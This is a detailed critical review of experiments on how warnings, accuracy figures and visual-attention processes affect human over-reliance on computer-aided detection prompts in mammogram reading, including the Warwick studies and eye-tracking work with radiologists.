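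Experiment 2 is worth taking seriously because its result for d′ is much stronger than its results for misses and false alarms, which are weak when taken separately. Differences in how readily people say "cancer" blur each of those measures but largely cancel out in d′. On wrongly prompted images, the volunteers who read the strong warning had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, with no difference in criterion (p = 0.79). They were therefore better at telling cancer from healthy tissue when the box was wrong, and weren't simply more cautious.

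The effect on misses when cancers were rare is less clear. Kunar and Watson suggest that the warning was too weak to overcome the low-prevalence effect, which is plausible. In Experiment 3, the warned group was also more reluctant overall to report a cancer than the benefits group (p = 0.02), which would tend to increase misses.

Chance could also explain the difference between the two experiments. Even if the warning reduced misses as much in Experiment 3 as it appeared to in Experiment 2, a comparison of two groups this small would detect the reduction only about 55% of the time. The results are consistent with the warning reducing misses at both prevalences or at neither.

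The scoring may also have hidden an improvement. Volunteers answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who missed the cancer but accepted a misplaced box would still score a hit. Suppose the benefits group spotted 70 of every 100 wrongly prompted cancers and accepted the wrong box on a fifth of the other 30, for a score of 76. If the warned group spotted 75 and accepted the wrong box on one in 20 of the rest, they would also score about 76, despite having found five more cancers. The distortion would be small if volunteers seldom accepted wrong boxes.

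### Cancers without a prompt

In both experiments, the strong warning made no detectable difference to how often readers found cancers that the system had not marked with a box. This is a serious limitation, because missing prompts did the most harm in the studies of professional readers by Alberdi and colleagues and by Taib and colleagues.

The wording may again be the reason. The message says that the boxes are often incorrect and tells people to ignore them, but that instruction doesn't apply to an image without a box. A volunteer who took the message seriously might have been suspicious of every box and still felt reassured when none appeared. The message doesn't mention that the software can fail to mark a cancer, though its opening sentence hints that people should search properly.

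A stronger warning may still have a modest benefit, because each group had only 20 volunteers and each volunteer saw only 20 unprompted cancers. The Bayes factor for misses in Experiment 2 was 0.39, which favours no difference by only about 2.5 to 1.

### Which false alarms count against a correct prompt?

In Experiment 3, the warned group also had a higher d′ on correctly prompted cancers, but the warning probably didn't help people use the correct prompts better.

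Calculating d′ requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. For correct prompts, the hit rate is the share of correctly boxed cancers that volunteers reported. But there can be no false alarms on correct prompts, because every box on a cancer-free image is wrong. Kunar and Watson must have taken the false-alarm rate from cancer-free images with a box, those without one, or both, and they do not specify which.

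The choice of healthy images for comparison can change the answer completely. A volunteer who says "cancer" whenever there is a box and "no cancer" otherwise would have nearly 100% hits and, on healthy images with a box, nearly 100% false alarms, giving a d′ close to zero. On healthy images without a box, the same volunteer would have no false alarms and appear almost perfect.

The results suggest that Kunar and Watson calculated the criterion for correct prompts using false alarms on healthy images with a box. In Experiment 2, the groups hardly differed in misses on correctly prompted cancers (d = 0.11) or in false alarms on healthy images without a box (d = 0.07), so a criterion calculated from those two rates should have been almost the same in both groups. But the warned group's criterion for correct prompts was significantly higher (d = 0.71). The most likely source is false alarms on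 healthy images with a box, where the difference between the groups was almost exactly as large (d = 0.72).

This is defensible, since a reader who sees a box has to decide whether it is correct. But it means that the same false alarms enter d′ for both correct and wrong prompts. The higher d′ on correct prompts in Experiment 3 therefore comes mostly from counting the fall in false alarms a second time. It doesn't show that the warned group found more of the cancers inside the boxes.

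The formula for d′ doesn't work for scores of 0% or 100%, so Kunar and Watson replaced those scores with slightly less extreme ones that depend on the number of images. A perfect score became 97.5% on the 20 wrongly prompted cancers and 99.2% on the 60 correctly prompted ones. Correct prompts therefore had a slightly higher maximum score, which affects comparisons between types of prompt. It doesn't bias the comparison between messages, because both groups saw the same number of images.

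### Were the boxes "often incorrect"?

Kunar and Watson describe their CAD as 60% accurate, meaning that 60% of the cancers had a box around them. But a volunteer looking at a box needs to know how often a box contains a cancer, which can be calculated from the numbers of images.

| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around a cancer | 60 | 60 |
| Boxes in the wrong place on an image with a cancer | 20 | 20 |
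| Boxes on cancer-free images | 25 | 225 |
| Share of boxes that marked a cancer | 57% (60 of 105) | 20% (60 of 305) |
| Chance of a cancer somewhere in an image with a box | 76% | 26% |
| Chance of a cancer in an image without a box | 21% | 3% |

In Experiment 2, 43% of the boxes were wrong, so it was fair to call them "often" incorrect, though most were right. In Experiment 3, 80% were wrong, so the same phrase was an understatement. This may be one reason the evidence on false alarms was stronger in Experiment 3, where volunteers who checked the boxes would have kept finding that the warning was true.

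The simulated software was equally good in both experiments, and its PPV fell only because cancers were rarer. At a prevalence of 1%, about 2% of its prompts would mark a cancer. The statement that prompts are often wrong is therefore true of almost any aid that marks healthy tissue fairly often where cancer is rare, even if it finds most cancers.

Whether it made sense to discount the boxes depends on how a volunteer would otherwise have used them. Answering "cancer" for every image with a box and "no cancer" for the rest was a poor strategy, especially in Experiment 3. It would have been right on 155 of 200 images in Experiment 2 and 755 of 1,000 in Experiment 3. Answering "no cancer" every time in Experiment 3 would have been right on 900 images, but would have missed every cancer.

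The boxes were still an excellent guide to where to look, so readers who ignored them lost useful information. Each box covered less than 1% of the area of a typical image, and together the boxes contained 60% of the cancers. Checking the box took very little effort and was often enough to find the cancer. The best advice would have been to check the box, judge its contents on their merits, and then search the rest of the image regardless of what the box showed.

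The volunteers evidently didn't ignore the boxes. Kunar and Watson placed the cancers at random, so anyone who ignored the boxes should have missed about the same share of cancers whether the box was right, wrong or absent. In both experiments, volunteers missed fewer cancers when the box was right, and this was also true of the warned group. The finding that a strong warning preserves the benefits of CAD therefore seems to depend on people not following the instruction to ignore the boxes.

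Even the preserved benefit of correct prompts is somewhat uncertain. The difference in misses on these prompts in Experiment 2 was tiny, but its confidence interval runs from about d = −0.5 to 0.7, so a moderate loss is possible.

Kunar and Watson conclude that volunteers still over-relied on CAD in all three experiments. The false alarms support this well, because Kunar and Watson put the boxes on random areas of healthy images, so only the box itself gave volunteers a reason to find those images more suspicious. The misses are less clear evidence because, as Kunar and Watson acknowledge, none of the experiments had a group without CAD to show how many cancers volunteers would have missed anyway.

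### A warning or an order?

A warning gives people a fact and leaves them to decide what to do about it, whereas they can follow an instruction without believing or even understanding the reason for it. The strong message contained both, along with a description of how people make mistakes.

If the volunteers responded to the claim that the boxes were often incorrect, accurate information about errors might help other readers in a similar way. But they may just have been following the experimenter's order to ignore the boxes. In that case, we could learn little from the result about how radiologists would respond to a notice on a commercial product, because a manufacturer would be unlikely to tell them to ignore the product's marks.

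Comparing Experiments 1 and 2 does not show that a warning works once it is strong enough. Experiment 1 also had benign masses, a second question about the type of mass, twice as many images and somewhat older volunteers, any of which could have affected how people used the boxes. Kunar and Watson report no statistical test of whether the messages had a larger effect in Experiment 2 than in Experiment 1, and a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the effects differed.

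Experiment 1 provides some evidence against mild warnings. It showed no sign that the message changed how volunteers responded to different kinds of prompt, and it would probably have detected a change as large as the one in Experiment 2. However, with two groups of 20, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized overall difference (d = 0.5), so it could have missed a modest effect of the mild warning.

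To separate the effects of a warning's parts, an experiment would have to give some volunteers only the claim that the system can be wrong and others only the order. It could then vary the strength of the warning independently, for example by changing "sometimes incorrect" to "often incorrect" and keeping everything else the same. Without such a comparison, it is unknown which part of a "strong warning" produces its effect.

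### The benefits message may have done harm

All three experiments compared a warning with a recommendation. No group received neutral instructions, so the gap between the groups in Experiment 2 could have come from either message.

Suppose that volunteers with neutral instructions would have missed 20% of the wrongly prompted cancers. The gap between the two groups would be five percentage points if the warning reduced misses to 15% and the benefits message did nothing, or if the warning did nothing and the benefits message increased misses to 25%. The strong benefits message could easily have increased misses, since it praised the accuracy of the boxes and asked people to use them.

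If the warning helped, developers and clinics should consider adding one, but if the benefits message did harm, it would be more important to stop overselling the software. Kunar and Watson worry about the second possibility, arguing that companies are likely to advertise their products' strengths and that this could be dangerous for readers. Their results are consistent with that concern but can't show how much of the gap came from the benefits message. The comparison doesn't fully support their broader conclusion that a few inexpensive instructions can "dramatically improve" the performance of people using CAD.

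*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells predominated. A simulated AI advised them on 60 images and made systematic errors in one direction. They then classified 25 more without advice, to show whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

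In the second of three experiments, 100 participants read a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased, while 98 received no such information. The warning reduced participants' tendency to acquire the AI's bias. Praise for the AI cannot explain the difference, because the comparison group read none. The result also suggests that a fairly general warning can have some effect, although Experiment 1 at Warwick might suggest otherwise.

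The tasks differ enough that both findings may be right. Vicente and Matute's participants had a clear rule for classifying the tissue, and the AI's errors followed a pattern that a suspicious person could notice. At Warwick, the wrong boxes appeared at random, and the hard part was finding the cancer. Vicente and Matute also had about five times as many people in each group, which made a modest effect easier to detect.

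Their third experiment included people who worked without AI. Participants who received both AI advice and a warning still made more errors than these unaided participants, so the warning only partly protected them. The AI in that experiment was consistently biased, and warned users could still do better with an aid that was right more often than they would without one.

### Time pressure and training

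Kunar and Watson considered whether volunteers followed the boxes because they felt rushed. In Experiment 2, volunteers had 10 seconds for each image but took an average of only 1.74 seconds in the benefits group and 1.60 seconds in the costs group. The researchers argue that volunteers had ample time and that the time limit does not explain their reliance on CAD.

The reply addresses the time limit, but people can hurry without one. The volunteers had 200 images to get through and nothing to gain by taking longer. Radiologists spend far longer on each case, and the extra time might make them either less dependent on a prompt or more likely to talk themselves into accepting it.

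The response times also complicate the explanation for why the warning worked. Kunar and Watson had expected people who knew the boxes were fallible to search the images more thoroughly, but the warned group did not take longer on average. They responded about a seventh of a second faster, a difference too small, given how much response times varied, to show that they searched less. An average over all images could conceal a longer search on the few with misplaced boxes. The warned volunteers may also have dismissed bad boxes faster and spent the time they saved on the rest of the image.

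Kunar and Watson accept that their volunteers, who lacked medical training, may have been more vulnerable to over-reliance than clinicians. But they cite Zheng and colleagues as evidence that radiologists over-rely on CAD too. They also cite Hupse and colleagues, who found that more experienced readers relied less on prompts, and suggest that trainee radiologists might therefore benefit most from a warning. They call for clinicians to repeat the experiments.

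This evidence supports the view that radiologists have a similar problem, but it doesn't show that a warning would affect them similarly. The volunteers' task was unusually well suited to a warning about wrong prompts. The cancers were easy to recognise, and the wrong boxes enclosed randomly chosen tissue, so volunteers could often reject a box just by looking at it sceptically. When real software marks healthy tissue, it does so because the tissue resembles cancer. A radiologist told to distrust the mark still has to decide whether the tissue is dangerous, and the warning contains no information about that.

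### Tests since 2023

No direct replication of the strong-warning finding appears to have been published by late 2026, with radiologists or with other untrained volunteers. Later papers mostly cite the finding while studying other questions. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, describe framing as a way to keep the benefits of CAD while reducing its costs. That fits the results for false alarms, but it omits that no reduction in misses was shown when cancers were rare. Their experiment included a no-CAD group, which the 2023 experiments lacked, but it tested accuracy figures rather than the strong warning. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also cites the 2023 experiments as evidence that what people are told about CAD affects how much they over-rely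 on it.

The closest test of a mild warning on people with medical knowledge also found no effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students saw advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. Half of them also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

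This fits the null result in Experiment 1, but it is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Few students took the advice, so a warning could not have reduced the number by much. The confidence interval is also wide, running from less than half the odds of changing a diagnosis to more than double. Kıyak and colleagues made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so a student who changed their diagnosis had not necessarily made an error that a warning should have prevented.

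Like the Warwick message, stronger interventions combine elements whose effects are hard to separate. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from a large language model, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who saw the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial had the neutral comparison that Kunar and Watson lacked, but every physician in the treatment group received both kinds of information. The rating may account for most of the improvement, because it could direct suspicion to a particular recommendation, whereas the Warwick warning applied equally to every box.

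## Why do readers still follow prompts they have been told to ignore?

Even after the strong warning, volunteers did worse when the box was wrong. Kunar and Watson concluded that people cannot help paying attention to the boxes. That may be true of the first glance, but to miss a cancer, a reader who first looks in the wrong place must also stop searching too soon, or see the cancer and dismiss it. People probably have more control over those steps.

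### How a box draws the eye

People can recognise only a few objects at a time, so they have to search an image piece by piece. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) explains the order of the search with a priority map, a constantly changing ranking of places to look. Attention goes to the highest-ranked place and, if there is nothing of interest there, moves to the next. A place ranks higher if it stands out from its surroundings, resembles the target, or is somewhere a target is likely to be. People also look sooner at features that have recently marked a target or brought a reward.

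A red box on a grey mammogram gets high priority for attention because it is conspicuous and because it often contains a cancer. Psychologists call the pull of a conspicuous object attentional capture. In Wolfe's model, such an object creates a peak in the priority map, and the reader usually looks there next. The effect of conspicuousness alone seems to fade quickly, so capture explains why a reader looks at the box first, but not why the reader fails to look elsewhere afterwards.

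### Can people suppress a conspicuous mark?

Psychologists disagree about how much people can control capture. Under Sawaki and Luck's signal suppression hypothesis, every conspicuous object produces a signal that attracts attention unless the person suppresses it first. According to *Re-examining electrophysiological evidence for proactive suppression of salient visual distractors* (2025), supporters believe people can suppress the signal when they search for a specific feature, such as a circle, but not when they search for whatever stands out.

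Theeuwes (2023) offers another explanation in *The Attentional Capture Debate*. When a target is hard to find, people examine a small part of the display at a time and don't attend to a conspicuous object elsewhere, but when the target is easy to spot, they spread their attention over the whole display and can't avoid attending to the object. Wang and Theeuwes tested this by briefly showing letters inside the objects and asking people which letters they had seen. With four objects, people reported fewer letters from the conspicuous one than from the others, as if they had suppressed it, but with ten objects they reported more letters from the conspicuous one.

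The question remains open. *Unpredictable singleton distractors in visual search can be subject to second-order suppression* (Drisdelle, Zivony and Eimer, 2025) still describes a vigorous debate, though *Within-trial and across-trial distractor rejection mechanisms* (2026) cites growing evidence that practice makes a conspicuous distractor less disruptive.

On either account, a reader might be able to resist a CAD box, since searching a mammogram is difficult and the box always looks the same. But in most of these experiments the conspicuous object is irrelevant, and people lose nothing by ignoring it. A CAD box often surrounds the cancer, and readers can't tell whether it does until they look. If they ignored every box, they would lose the help of the correct ones.

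Volunteers who had read that they should ignore the prompt boxes still kept finding cancers inside them. Kunar and Watson suggest that this experience keeps the boxes attractive. They note that the idea could be tested with boxes that were always wrong, although no real system would behave that way.

### Stopping before the search is complete

A reader who has found nothing has to decide when to stop searching. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that people use two thresholds. A quitting threshold determines how long they search before answering "absent", and a decision criterion determines how much evidence they need before they call an item a target.

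The evidence came from a simulated baggage search. When 98% of the bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms and took much longer to answer "absent". In a second experiment, target prevalence rose and fell over 1,000 trials. People's decision criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" varied with prevalence, but their sensitivity (d′) did not.

A CAD box also changes the odds that an image contains a cancer, and finding nothing inside the box changes them again. In Experiment 2 at Warwick, 20 of the 45 images with a wrong box (44%) had a cancer elsewhere. In Experiment 3, where cancers were rarer, only 20 of 245 did (8%). Volunteers who recognized that a box was wrong therefore had much less reason to keep searching in Experiment 3. This may partly explain why the strong warning had no detectable effect on misses there.

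In Wolfe's model, people lower their quitting threshold slightly after each correct "absent" response and raise it sharply after a miss. But mammogram readers seldom learn promptly about a miss, and they may not notice that they stopped early. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes evidence that people are poor at marking where they looked, even right after examining a scene for three seconds. A reader could therefore believe they had ignored a prompt and searched the whole image when they had not.

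The early eye-tracking evidence on CAD comes from *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), which tested 47 untrained observers. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), the observers looked at less of the display when it had CAD marks, and they were more likely to miss a target when a mark was on something else. If they had been quitting early, they would be expected to respond faster, but they did not. They may have spent the time on the marks instead of on the rest of the image.

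### When the marks are usually wrong

Moher and colleagues then tested whether people stop early because a mark is conspicuous or because they have learned to rely on it. They analysed results from 163 people who looked for a T among Ls on a background resembling breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T.

One group saw no marks. The other two saw red circles, which enclosed the target, a T, in 75% of the images that had one for the second group and in only 25% for the third. For both of these groups, half of the images without a T also had a circle. Both read the same instructions, that a circle would sometimes enclose the target, and had to learn from experience how reliable the circles were.

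| | No circles | More reliable circles | Less reliable circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T when the circle enclosed it | 63% (all images with a T) | 89% | 84% |
| Found the T when the circle was elsewhere | 63% (all images with a T) | 42% | 62% |
| Average time to find a circled T | 3.3 seconds (all images with a T) | 1.5 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Average time to answer "absent" correctly when a circle was on an L | 4.4 seconds (same images, no circle) | 3.3 seconds | 4.5 seconds |

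People with the less reliable circles still seem to have looked at them early, since they found a circled T almost a second faster than people without circles. But they kept searching when the circle was wrong, and they missed no more targets than the group without circles. A mark can evidently attract attention without making people give up on the rest of the image. This is a good reason to think a warning could help even if it can't stop the mark from attracting attention.

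The people who stopped early had some reason to. Once they had found an L inside a more reliable circle, the chance of a T elsewhere was only 20% (25 images in 125). With less reliable circles, it was 43% (75 in 175). When asked, the two groups estimated the chance at about 23% and 37%, so they had a fairly good sense of the odds.

A warning can persuade readers to search further at first, but if the prompts are usually right, readers' own experience will gradually contradict it. The experiment can't show how quickly that would happen, because nobody received a warning.

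The study also can't show what happens when an image contains a target but no circle, because in the two groups that saw circles, every image with a T also had a circle. People with the more reliable circles answered "absent" faster on images without one, taking 3.5 seconds compared with 4.4 for the group that never saw circles. If some of those images had contained a T, they would probably have missed some by answering so quickly.

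### Does it help to ask for accuracy?

*Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy* (Lawrence, Cochrane and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could overcome early quitting if they had a reason to be careful. The study analysed results from 166 people who searched for an upright blue bar among slanted ones. Half the displays also contained a large red bar that was never the target. In one part of the experiment, participants earned points for correct answers and had to wait through a five-second message after each error. In another, they earned points for speed.

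When accuracy mattered, participants missed 4.7% of targets with the red bar present and 3.1% without it. When speed mattered, they missed 25.4% and 21.7%. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that the emphasis on accuracy reduced the harm from the red bar. This is right if we count the extra misses, since the bar added 1.6 percentage points when accuracy mattered and 3.7 when speed mattered. But in relative terms, it increased misses by about half in the first case and only about a sixth in the second. Participants missed far fewer targets overall when they were trying to be accurate, but the red bar still distracted them.

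When people found the target, the red bar also slowed them by a similar proportion in both conditions, so the incentives don't seem to have reduced capture. However, the instructions asked only for accuracy and did not warn about the red bar. People also got feedback on every answer, which a screening service could not provide.

### How a prompt changes the reader's judgement

A misplaced prompt can mislead readers about what a cancer is even when they find it. Volunteers tested by Kunar and colleagues and by Kunar and Watson called more detected cancers benign when the prompt box marked another spot. Kunar and Watson say the effect has not appeared in all their work.

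In Kunar and Watson's first experiment, the boxes marked benign masses and cancers equally often, so a box elsewhere in the image was no evidence that an unmarked mass was benign. But the instructions described the boxes as sometimes highlighting cancers, so a volunteer could reasonably have inferred that the software had analyzed the unmarked mass and classified it as benign.

False alarms also depend on judgement. A box can make someone look at healthy tissue, but they raise a false alarm only if they decide the tissue is cancerous. Over-reliance probably doesn't require a conspicuous mark either, since *The message matters* (2024) found that people also over-rely on plain text messages.

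### Separating capture from over-reliance

*Sensitive to a T*, a thesis from Macquarie University, tried to separate a mark's effect on attention from reliance on the information it provides. Participants again searched for a T among Ls in simulated breast tissue. In the first two experiments, CAD gave advice without marking a location. This advice improved overall performance when participants answered "present" or "absent", but not when they had to show where the target was. Even then, it changed how often they missed targets, so the information had an effect although no mark drew their attention to a location.

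The third experiment used marks on the image. Participants missed more targets when they answered "present" or "absent" than when they had to locate the target, perhaps because the simpler answer encouraged a less thorough search. Radiologists have to locate what they find, so the Warwick experiments may have encouraged less thorough searching than clinical work does.

When CAD marked the wrong item, participants missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms than without CAD. The thesis attributes the misses to capture, arguing that people who trusted a wrong mark should have raised more false alarms. The drop in false alarms is reasonable evidence that participants weren't simply accepting the marks. But the same pattern would appear if they checked the mark, rejected it and stopped early, or if they had become more reluctant to report a target. Moher and colleagues showed that stopping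 early depends on how reliable people have found the marks to be, so it is partly a form of reliance.

The Warwick volunteers did the opposite and raised more false alarms when the box was wrong. The task may explain the difference. A person who looks closely at an L can usually see that it isn't a T, while a novice who looks closely at a patch of breast tissue may still be unsure and defer to the box.

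### What a warning could change

The three processes lead to different errors, so the errors that a warning reduces are a clue to how it works.

| Process | Cancer outside a wrong prompt | Healthy image with a wrong prompt | Cancer with no prompt | What a warning might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A delay, but no miss if the search continues | No false alarm if the reader judges the tissue correctly | No effect, as there is no mark | Probably little |
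| Early stopping | More misses | No extra false alarms, and perhaps fewer | More misses | Persuade the reader to search the rest of the image |
| Changed judgement | More misses if the cancer seems harmless, but some accidental hits if the reader accepts the prompt | More false alarms | More misses if the lack of a prompt seems reassuring | Persuade the reader to judge the tissue on its merits |

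At Warwick, the strong warning most consistently reduced false alarms on healthy images with a box, which suggests that it changed how volunteers judged the tissue inside the box. Misses fell in Experiment 2, which could be because the warned volunteers searched longer or judged better. Longer searching seems less likely, since the warned group took no more time on average.

Capture by a prompt can't explain why readers miss cancers that have no prompt, and these misses harmed professional readers' performance most. A radiologist who overlooks an unmarked cancer has either stopped searching too soon or felt reassured by the absence of a prompt. A warning could in principle affect both, although the strong warning at Warwick had no detectable effect on these misses.

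### What radiologists look at

The best evidence on how prompts affect professionals' searches is more encouraging. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 breast screening radiologists as they read 150 examinations, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. The AI marked suspicious regions and gave each a score from 1 to 100.

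| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast they looked at closely | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Total reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

The area under the curve was clearly higher with AI. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. The changes in sensitivity and specificity could have been due to chance. With AI, the radiologists looked closely at about a seventh less of the breast but did not finish significantly faster. Like Drew's observers, they seem to have moved their attention from the rest of the image to the suspicious parts.

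The readers did not look at the lesion any sooner with AI, which is surprising if the marks captured their attention. Experienced radiologists may find most visible lesions within a few seconds anyway, so a mark can save them little time. Marks may draw attention more strongly in other kinds of scan. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study in which CAD drew radiologists' attention to growths in CT scans of the bowel more quickly, but also lengthened their reading time.

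In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers said that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. This habit is efficient when the scores are right, but it directs attention away from the part of the breast that needs it when the AI misses a cancer. Averages over 150 examinations can't show how often that happened, though in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, gaze changed very little even on cancers the AI had missed.

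To reduce the risk, Gommers recommends highly accurate AI, radiologists who feel accountable for their decisions, and training in interpreting the AI's output critically. More accurate AI would leave fewer errors to catch. But in the experiment by Moher and colleagues, a wrong circle lowered detection by 21 percentage points when the circles were usually reliable, and by almost nothing when they were unreliable. If radiologists adapt in the same way, better software will help them find more cancers but make them less likely to notice the ones it misses.

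## Does telling readers how accurate the system is work as a warning?

In the main test of telling readers how accurate the system is, people who learned the figure missed as many cancers as people who didn't, and they raised somewhat more false alarms when the system was poor. An accuracy figure could still be a better warning than a general statement that the system can fail, because readers could use it to decide how much weight to give a prompt. Part of the difficulty is that "accuracy" can mean several things, and the figure in that test was a poor guide to whether any particular prompt was right.

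### A figure given or withheld

The 2024 transparency experiment by Kunar and colleagues tested 645 people recruited online, none of them medical professionals. Each searched 200 mammograms of the same kind used in the other Warwick experiments, and 12 of the 200 (6%) contained a cancer. Participants had to score above 70% in training before starting, and they confirmed every answer with a second key press to rule out slips.

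Six groups of about 100 people each used a simulated CAD system that put a red box around 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. For each version, one group was told the percentage and another was not. A seventh group of 44 people had no CAD. Volunteers who were told the percentage for the 83% version read that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time".

All six groups with CAD also read that a box could be in the wrong place and that a cancer could have no box. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding an accuracy figure to this mild warning.

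### More false alarms, but no more misses

Volunteers missed fewer cancers when the system marked more of them, but knowing the system's accuracy made no detectable difference to misses (p = 0.90). With about 300 people in each group, the comparison would probably have detected a difference as small as a quarter of a standard deviation. But it combined all kinds of prompt, so if people who knew the accuracy found more of the cancers inside boxes and fewer of those outside, the two changes could have cancelled out. The experiment could hardly have separated these changes for the best system, which left only one cancer without a box and misplaced the box on another.

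Volunteers who knew the system's accuracy raised more false alarms than those who did not when it marked 33% of cancers (d = 0.32) or 67% (d = 0.45), but not when it marked 83% (d = 0.03). The evidence for a difference is weak for the 33% system, with a Bayes factor of 1.7, and much stronger for the 67% system, at about 16. For the 83% system, the results favour no difference by about six to one. Even the largest effect is moderate. If we picked one volunteer at random from each of the two groups with the 67% system, the one who knew its accuracy would have raised more false alarms about 62% of the time.

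People who knew the figure also had lower discriminability (d′) and PPV overall, and were more inclined to report a cancer. These effects were small. Partial eta squared was between 0.01 and 0.02, which means that whether people knew the figure accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in scores that other factors didn't explain.

Kunar and colleagues describe harm on several measures, but most of those measures reflect the same false alarms. For example, they report a higher recall rate, which is the share of all images that a volunteer called positive. Since 188 of the 200 images had no cancer, this rate is nearly the same as the false-alarm rate. PPV also falls automatically when false alarms rise and hits don't.

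University of Warwick's press release, *AI overreliance results in less accurate cancer diagnosis*, wrongly claims that people who knew the system's accuracy were "much less likely to correctly identify cancer" than those who had AI help without knowing its accuracy. Both groups found just as many cancers. The release also reports a decrease in recalls of women who had cancer, which seems to be a misunderstanding of PPV, the share of recalled women who have cancer. If a reader finds ten of 12 cancers and wrongly recalls 20 healthy women, PPV is 33%. If the reader instead recalls 30 healthy women and finds the same ten cancers, PPV falls to 25%. The mistake may come from the paper, whose discussion explains the lower PPV as fewer recalls of women who had cancer. Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* correctly reports no effect on misses and more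 false alarms for the two poorer systems.

### Eighty-three per cent of what?

Volunteers read the system's sensitivity, the share of cancers it marked, but to judge a box they needed the system's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of boxes that contain a cancer. The image counts in each condition show how much the two differed.

| | 33% system | 67% system | 83% system |
|---|---|---|---|
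| Cancers with a box around them | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Cancers with a box in the wrong place | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cancers with no box | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Boxes on cancer-free images | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Share of boxes that marked a cancer | 7% (4 of 55) | 14% (8 of 57) | 17% (10 of 58) |
| Chance of a cancer in an image without a box | 2.8% (4 of 145) | 1.4% (2 of 143) | 0.7% (1 of 142) |
| Share of all images on which the system was right | 72.5% | 74.5% | 75.5% |

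Even the best system's boxes were wrong five times out of six, because all three systems marked a quarter of the healthy images, and healthy images far outnumbered those with cancer. The message about accuracy did not include this. By another common definition of accuracy, the share of all images that a system gets right, the three systems were almost equally accurate.

A volunteer could easily have taken "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time" to mean that 83% of the boxes were right. In fact, the system put a box on 83% of the cancers, but only 17% of its boxes contained a cancer. Someone who confused the two figures would think a box was almost five times as likely to contain a cancer as it really was.

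The experiment didn't test this interpretation, since Kunar and colleagues didn't ask volunteers what they thought the figure meant or how far they trusted the boxes. It also fits the results poorly. If volunteers had generally confused the two numbers, false alarms should have risen most with the highest figure, but they rose only with the two lower ones. The confusion is a good reason not to give readers a sensitivity figure on its own, but it probably isn't the main explanation for the extra false alarms.

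### How well do radiologists handle these numbers?

Radiologists might be expected to understand the difference better than volunteers. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested 28 practising radiologists at conferences in Chicago and 25 people without professional training. Only three of the radiologists specialised in mammography.

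Participants read the prevalence of cancer, a CAD system's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and whether the system had called a woman's mammogram positive or negative. They then estimated the chance that she had cancer, without seeing the mammogram. Branch and colleagues gave each rate both as a decimal and as a frequency, such as 5 in 1,000, because some people, including clinicians, find frequencies easier.

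In one case, the prevalence was 0.5%, the system had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it had called the mammogram positive. Bayes' rule gives the chance of cancer as the share of all positive results that come from women who have it:

P(cancer | positive) = (prevalence × hit rate) ÷ [(prevalence × hit rate) + ((1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)]

= (0.005 × 0.95) ÷ [(0.005 × 0.95) + (0.995 × 0.05)] ≈ 0.087

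If 100 of 20,000 women have cancer, a system that is "95% accurate" for both women with cancer and women without it marks 95 of the 100 who have cancer and 995 of the 19,900 who don't. So 95 of the 1,090 women with a positive result, or about 9%, have cancer.

Across all the cases, the radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high, and the other participants' were 37 points too high. These errors were partly due to the choice of cases. In 38 of the 40 combinations of rates, the right answer was below 18%, so anyone who guessed near the middle of the scale would have overestimated badly. But guessing can't fully explain the estimates, since both groups gave higher ones when the system had called the mammogram positive.

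The clearest mistakes came when the system had a hit rate of 100% and called the mammogram negative. A system that finds every cancer can't be wrong when it finds none, so the chance of cancer was zero. The radiologists still gave estimates above zero, and the participants without professional training, who also made recall decisions, often recalled these women. Both groups may understandably have doubted that the system was perfect, but they still didn't use the hit rate as given.

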